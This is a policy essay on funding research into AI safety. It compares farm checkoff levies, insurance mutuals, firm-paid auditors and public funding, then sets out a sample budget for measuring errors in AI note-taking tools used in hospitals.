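American farmers pay levies called checkoffs on many products to fund shared research and advertising, such as the "Got Milk?" campaign. The name comes from the box farmers once ticked to contribute, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Checkoff Programs*. Many checkoffs are now compulsory, and farmers usually pay a set amount per unit sold.

In 2008, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Farm Promotion ("Check-Off") Programs* counted eighteen products with a federal levy. The beef levy raised $79.8 million a year and the blueberry levy $1.9 million. Boards of producers run the schemes and reimburse the Department of Agriculture for supervising them. Most schemes need a producer vote to begin or end, and the boards may not spend the money on lobbying, according to PolicyRisk.

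The voting rule can decide whether a worthwhile levy passes. Suppose 20 large hospital groups each spend £15 million a year on AI note-takers and 400 small hospitals each spend £500,000. A 2% levy costs each large group £300,000 and each small hospital £10,000. If the findings are worth £50,000 to every group and hospital, the programme brings £21 million of benefit for £10 million. With one vote each, the levy passes by 400 to 20. If votes are weighted by spending, the large groups hold 60% of the votes and the levy fails. A cap on the largest payments might persuade some large groups to support it, but the small hospitals would then pay more.

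Farm levies have high estimated returns. Harry Kaiser, an economist at Cornell University, estimated that the beef levy returned $13.41 to producers for each dollar they paid between 2019 and 2023, according to the Cattlemen's Beef Board (2024). In 2017, he estimated a return of 25 to 1 for the pork levy, according to the American Association of Swine Veterinarians (AASV).

Readers have several reasons to be careful with these figures. American law requires an independent evaluation of the beef levy at least every five years, according to AgNews 890, but the beef board commissions it, and the levy's managers have hired Kaiser for decades, according to the Oklahoma Farm Report (2024). He has carried out more than 130 such studies, and few people can know the subject better. Still, a board that needs producers' support has little reason to look for a more sceptical evaluator. Somebody other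 than an AI levy's own board should choose its evaluator.

The beef figure also comes from a statistical model of demand, not from a comparison of places with and without the advertising. It includes only beef producers' gains, so if an advertisement persuades someone to buy beef instead of chicken, it leaves out the chicken farmer's loss. If another dollar earned anything like $13, producers should be voting to pay far more. Either the next dollar earns much less than the average one, or many producers don't believe the figure.

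Some producers object to paying at all. The Congressional Research Service's report (Becker 2008) notes that supporters see the levies as self-help, while some farmers see them as a tax. Ranchers challenged the beef levy, complaining that it made them pay for advertisements that treated all beef as the same when they wanted to sell American or certified Angus beef as better. The Supreme Court upheld the levy in 2005.

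A vendor with an unusually accurate note-taker would have the same complaint about a campaign to reassure the public that AI note-takers are safe. It would have less to complain about if the levy paid to measure and publish error rates for each named product, because its own would look good. A law that creates an AI levy should therefore forbid spending on promotion as well as lobbying. It should also give deployers most of the votes. Beef producers agreed to a levy meant to increase their sales, but vendors are unlikely to vote for one that pays for finding faults in their products.

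### Making insurance pay for research

A flat levy charges careful and careless firms at the same rate, while an insurer can offer careful firms a lower premium. An insurer may also have its own reasons to pay for research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the right kind of compulsory insurance would in effect make AI developers fund safety research together. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but says it did not fund the paper.)

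Suppose six developers each face £50 million a year in expected claims, and a £20 million research project would cut each developer's claims by a tenth. Each would save £5 million, so no developer would pay for the project alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. A single insurer that covered all six would save £30 million and would fund the project. If the six developers owned that insurer equally, each would in effect pay about £3.3 million to save £5 million.

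Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to provide it. If they refused, regulators could force insurance companies to cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. The insurance companies would then share the cost of research. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) has since proposed a mutual that would also enforce standards and review incidents.

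The model is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up an institute that inspects plants and does research. They also set up a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself. But the operators already had liability cover from another insurer before the accident, and that hadn't prevented the accident. Federal regulators could also revoke a plant's licence both before and after 1979, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from insurance.

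The plan can fail if companies are allowed to insure themselves. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If the law accepted captives, each would save only its own parent's £5 million, and nobody would pay for the £20 million project. Trout would therefore ban them. The plan can also fail if the cover is too small or excludes catastrophes. He expects that if limits were around $100 million, insurers would wait for losses instead of studying the risk beforehand.

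Few insurers may want to sell the cover he has in mind. His conversations with them suggest that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the limit, and that sellers would be scarce for limits much above $500 million. Insurers are already pulling back from AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

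Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer has no claims to reduce if victims can't win compensation. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this argument against relying on insurance alone. The type of liability matters too. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, and courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then keep claims down by keeping standards low, and would have a reason to avoid research that showed how much safer its clients could be. Strict liability removes that reason, because a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

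The most serious doubt is whether insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how American officials hoped in 2012 that cyber insurers would discover which security measures worked and reward firms for using them. Most insurers instead set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which could show that a firm encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. They sometimes avoided collecting details of incidents because those details might be used against their clients in court. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and premiums rose sharply.

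Trout replies that even crude premiums make risky activity more expensive, and that insurers can refuse to cover a firm that lacks basic protections. This is a fair defence of insurance as a deterrent, but it doesn't show that insurance produces much learning, because an insurer that prices by revenue doesn't need to know what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes incident data, standards and monitoring among the things insurers need to build before they can cover AI agents sustainably, so somebody else may have to pay for what is learned in the first years of deployment.

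Even a successful mutual would leave most of that knowledge unfunded. Trout's version covers catastrophes at a few developers, so it would not cover errors such as an AI note-taker inventing allergies. It would also have no reason of its own to publish what it learned, so the law would have to require it to. Its members might not bear the cost, either. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld observes in an abstract on LexBlog that the public ultimately pays for firms' liabilities through higher prices.

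### Auditors that firms choose and pay

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By then, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

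Under this arrangement, the companies pay, and they also choose who receives the money unless the government adds conditions. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) compares such arrangements to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies competed for business from the firms whose securities they rated, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

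Suppose an auditor earns £1 million a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for ten years. If a harsh report carries a 40% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor £4 million on average. If being exposed for a lenient report would cost the auditor £50 million in other business, leniency is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below 8%. Publishing the reports and having a second auditor recheck a few at random would raise that chance. A public body could also collect the fees and assign the auditors, so that developers would pay for audits without choosing who did them.

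Weil proposes that insurers commission the assessments, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became the product-testing company UL, and car insurers now fund crash ratings. He accepts that the approach doesn't work for the most extreme catastrophes, since an insurer can't lose more than it has.

A good audit could still add to public knowledge. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could confirm how often people used each product, check that the developer had reported the incidents it found, and test its monitoring with fake incidents. If all six auditors published those results in the same format, outsiders could compare the companies' incident rates for the first time.

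However, none of the dated commitments requires a company to publish anything. The auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company's standards are internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its rules even if those rules were weak. The commitments also don't cover hospitals, which hold the evidence of what happened to patients.

### Should taxpayers fund the safety of profitable firms?

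Many people will object to spending taxes on the safety of AI products when the developers raise tens of billions of dollars for computing. They are right about much of the work, because testing a product before selling it is an ordinary business cost, and a grant for it mostly adds to the firm's profit.

But charging firms doesn't ensure that anyone studies the questions they would rather avoid. No vendor wants to discover that clinicians who have used AI for two years have become worse at spotting errors, because the finding could deter hospitals from buying any product on the market. Vendors also won't fund comparisons they expect to lose. If they had to spend £10 million a year on safety research of their choice, they would probably spend most of it improving their products. Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI governance, accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that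 liability alone doesn't fill this gap either.

A government can address both the objection about who pays and the reply about who chooses by charging firms and having an independent body choose the studies. Firms that pay will still want a say, and on many subjects they should have one, because they know where their products are weak. It would therefore be sensible to keep a small part of the budget outside their control. Of the £10 million, a levy on firms might supply £8 million and general taxation £2 million, with the tax money reserved for questions that the firms' representatives had turned down.

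Taxpayers would gain from that £2 million, since they are also the patients and benefit claimants whom a bad system would harm. But a government can put pressure on the people who spend its money, as the American safety centre's experience suggests. So the body would need a budget fixed for several years and a legal duty to publish its findings, including those that embarrass ministers.

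## Choosing a mix of instruments: AI note-taking in hospitals

A funder with about £2 million a year to learn about AI note-takers could spend it all on one large trial or divide it among a pilot, a reporting office, product tests and advisers. The best split depends on what hospitals already know about these products.

### What recent studies found

Errors are common in AI-written notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models rejected any finding it could reasonably dispute. About 31% of the notes had at least one confirmed error, most often a wrong or missing allergy or medicine. One note recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible. That error could lead doctors to withhold aspirin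 from someone having a heart attack.

That 31% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and another upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be real errors. Either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

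*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and they couldn't report errors they had overlooked.

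AI note-taking saves clinicians a modest amount of time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at UCLA that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to neither. One product cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5%, and the other made no significant difference. Physicians used the products in only about a third of visits, so the saving per use may have been larger. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), which covered 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, found a saving of about 20 minutes a day. The hospital and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the Wisconsin trial, and the vendor contributed nothing.

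Non-randomised studies found similar results. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that clinicians at five American institutions who adopted AI note-takers spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours. Only 32% of them used the tools in most visits, and their after-hours work didn't change significantly, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. In Dutch general practice, *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of 43 seconds per consultation. NHS England promises up to two or three minutes in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026).

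Users are poor judges of the time they save. In one American medical group, computer logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes, while most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic (*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). The two figures cover somewhat different work and different groups of users, but a pilot should rely on logs rather than surveys.

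There is much less evidence on how carefully clinicians check the notes. At Davis, clinicians left 15% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another. In a Melbourne emergency department, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none (*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*). The drafts may have contained little that was false, or clinicians may notice missing details more readily than invented ones. Counting edits can't show how carefully clinicians check, because a clinician may read a correct note closely and change nothing.

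*For the record*, a review, cites a study in which checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Participants in MHRA's AI Airlock expected clinicians to check less carefully as they came to trust the product. None of these studies shows whether that happens. The Davis and UCLA studies lasted two months and the Wisconsin trial 24 weeks.

### Matching questions to instruments

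Peek, Woodward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?* that the NHS is adopting these products quickly on evidence that often comes from weak study designs. The largest NHS pilot covered 17,452 consultations at nine sites, but it compared clinicians before and after they got the product, without randomising. According to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the pilot's researchers chose not to score the notes because raters in an earlier phase had disagreed so much.

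An independent evaluation in four NHS trusts should report in February 2027. It will measure time, costs and staff experience. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) excludes errors in the notes from the evaluation and leaves general practice, long-term patient outcomes and comparisons between vendors to future research. A new funder should therefore spend little on measuring time and concentrate on the questions below.

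| What hospitals need to know | Instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors remain after clinicians sign | Pilot | Reviewers need both recordings and signed notes |
| Whether clinicians check less carefully over a year | Pilot | Researchers can give the same people practice notes with planted errors |
| Which products make the fewest errors | Shared test | Every product can draft notes from the same consultations |
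| What kinds of rare harm occur | Reporting office | It can collect cases from every hospital |
| How often a known rare harm occurs | Search of health records | Records include patients who came to no harm |
| How a small hospital should respond | Advisers | Staff may not know how to apply a general finding |
| How software could catch omissions | Prize | The target is clear, but the best developer is unknown |

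The prize would fill a gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models can check what a note contains but do little better than chance at spotting what it leaves out. Until models get better at this, people will have to look for omissions, which makes every other instrument more expensive.

### What a pilot and a reporting office would find

The rest of this example relies on assumptions, because nobody has measured how often these notes harm patients. Suppose 200 hospitals, 150 of them small, produce 10 million AI-drafted notes a year, and one note in 20,000 harms a patient. Ten vendors supply the products, and each updates its model twice a year.

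A pilot of 30,000 notes has a 78% chance of containing at least one harmful note, but staff might not recognise it. If they missed 94% of harms, the share of drug reactions that typically goes unreported, the chance of learning about even one would be 9%. If a pilot found exactly one case, the rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 1.2 million.

The pilot is much better at measuring common errors. Suppose reviewers compare 3,000 of the notes with the recordings and find a serious error in 5.3%, the share at Davis. They would have about 159 notes with serious errors to study, and could estimate the true rate at between roughly 4.5% and 6.1%. The range would be somewhat wider if notes by the same clinician tended to be alike.

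The 10 million notes would include 500 harmful ones a year. If 94% of those went unreported, the reporting office would receive 30 reports, enough to reveal most of the main kinds of harm. A kind that made up a tenth of the harmful notes would have a 95% chance of being reported at least once in a year, and a kind that made up a fiftieth would have a 45% chance.

The 30 reports can't establish the rate because the office wouldn't know what share of cases had gone unreported. Searching health records could help estimate it, but only once analysts know what to look for. Suppose all 500 harms were allergic reactions, and 10 million similar consultations without AI led to 1,000 such reactions. A rise to 1,500 would be unmistakable. If the harms were instead spread evenly over ten diagnoses, each with 1,000 cases without AI, each count would rise to only 1,050, which could easily be chance. Analysts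 could use the reports to choose which diagnosis to examine first. The search would work only if the notes already recorded the product and version.

### A sample yearly budget

The budget assumes that each staff member costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, and that checking a note against its recording takes 15 minutes at £80 an hour, or £20 per note.

| Part | What the money buys | Cost | Who pays |
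|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30,000 notes from one widely used product, with 3,000 checked | £700,000 | Taxpayers |
| Reporting office | Four staff | £400,000 | Taxpayers at first, then a levy on vendors |
| Shared test | Ten products, tested twice a year on 300 consultations | £500,000 | Vendors £120,000, taxpayers £380,000 |
| Advisers | Eight days a year for each of 150 small hospitals | £550,000 | Taxpayers, through vouchers |
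| Total | | £2,150,000 | |

Checking the pilot's notes costs only £60,000. Four researchers cost another £400,000, and compensating hospitals for staff time and patient follow-up costs £240,000. Taxpayers should fund the pilot because no single hospital would gain enough to justify paying for it. For comparison, the nine-site NHS pilot received £500,000 from NHS England, according to Tortus, whose product it tested.

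At ten hours each, the 30 reports of harm would take an analyst only about 300 hours a year. The office would spend the rest of its time on near misses, such as an invented allergy that a nurse caught, and on collecting counts of notes for each product and version.

The shared test would spare each hospital from repeating the same work. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers that have certified themselves, but leaves all assurance to local organisations. Vendors would pay £6,000 each time a product is tested, to cover the cost of checking 300 notes. Taxpayers would pay for the two staff and the new consultations, which vendors mustn't see in advance.

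Ontario's experience shows why the scoring rules matter. Government testers found at least one problem with each of 20 vendors' products, and 45% of the products invented content (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). The province still approved all 20. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30% (Tech Newsday, *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*). A shared test should set a minimum standard of accuracy that no other strength can offset. Its instructions to reviewers should also be published, because they can greatly change the results.

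Advisers would help small hospitals use the results and check their own notes. CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor wanted the software to require users to confirm they had checked each note. That costs little, but clinicians can tick a box without reading the note. An adviser could instead show a hospital how to plant errors in notes and test whether staff catch them.

A levy can't fund this budget yet. If each clinician writes 2,000 AI-drafted notes a year, 10 million notes a year require 5,000 licences. At £500 per licence, vendors would earn £2.5 million, and a 2% levy would raise only £50,000. At 200 million notes a year, it would raise £1 million, so vendors could take over paying for the reporting office and part of the pilot.

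The programme also has to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. If each harmful note costs patients and hospitals £20,000 on average, the programme must prevent 108 of the 500 cases a year to break even, which is a demanding target. At 50 million notes there would be 2,500 cases, and it would need to prevent only about 4% of them. The budget therefore makes most sense when the funder expects use to grow quickly.

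### How the mix changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All costs are in millions of pounds a year.

| Assumption | Pilot | Reporting office | Shared test | Advisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 2.15 |
| Harm in 1 note in 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| Harm in 1 note in 200,000 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
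| 30 vendors | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 2.39 |
| Monthly updates | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2.35 |

If harm were ten times as common, the pilot would contain about 15 cases. Researchers could estimate the rate at between about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 3,600 if they followed patients closely enough to find every case. The office would receive 300 reports a year and need two more analysts. Each year 5,000 patients would be harmed, so the funder should also double the advisers' time, and hospitals should stop extending the product to new departments until vendors fix the main faults.

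If harm were a tenth as common, the pilot would have a 14% chance of containing a case, and the office would receive about three reports a year, which an existing medical device regulator could handle. The funder could run the pilot every third year, to track common errors, and halve the advisers' time. The remaining spending of £1.11 million would still exceed the £1 million cost of the harm, so the funder would need another reason to justify it, such as the time clinicians waste correcting common errors.

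The shared test is more valuable when there are more vendors. If there were 30, the 30 reports of harm would average one per vendor, far too few to compare products. Testing 30 products costs £240,000 more than testing ten, but the vendors' fees cover the difference. With a single vendor there would be nothing to compare, so the funder could drop most of the test. The funder could also make that vendor pay for the pilot as a condition of the contract, because it would gain more from the findings than any one of ten vendors would.

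Frequent updates make every result go out of date sooner. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), critics of the Ontario audit complained that better systems had appeared since the tests. The nine-site NHS pilot locked each site to one version during the study. In Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann could not control updates and got no notice of them, so they watched usage data for sudden shifts. Small changes can matter a great deal. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that, before the Wisconsin trial began, a problem with a new note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35% until staff fixed it.

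Running the full test every month would cost £1.1 million a year. A cheaper plan, for an extra £100,000, would keep two full tests a year and check each of the other ten updates on 50 consultations. These smaller checks would catch a collapse like Wisconsin's but could miss a modest rise in errors. The pilot's reviewers should therefore check 250 notes every month, which would detect a doubling of serious errors about nine times in ten. One more adviser could send hospitals warnings about new versions.

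### The instruments compared

This table takes its yearly costs from the original example where the budget covers the instrument.

| Instrument | What it reveals | Speed | Cost to the state | Main failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Common errors, time saved, how well staff check | About a year | £700,000 | Too small to measure rare harm | Good on time saved, weaker on safety |
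| Reporting office | New kinds of rare harm | Days to months after someone notices harm | £400,000 | Most cases go unreported | Good for medicines, thin for AI |
| Search of health records | Rates of harms already suspected | Years to build, then months per question | Millions of pounds | Records don't show whether AI was involved | Good for medicines, untested for AI notes |
| Shared test | Differences between products | Weeks | £380,000 after fees | Leaves out how clinicians use the product | Moderate, since results depend on the reviewing standard |
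| Prize or purchase commitment | Whether anyone can build a particular safeguard | One to two years or more | The prize or subsidy, plus testing | Entries can pass the test without solving the problem | Good on attracting entrants, weaker on invention |
| Consortium | Error rates across many hospitals | A year or more to agree rules | Low if members pay | Members withhold bad results | Mostly individual cases |
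| Advisers | Problems in everyday use | Weeks after hiring | £550,000 | Hospitals can't or don't act on the advice | Mixed in farming, little for AI |
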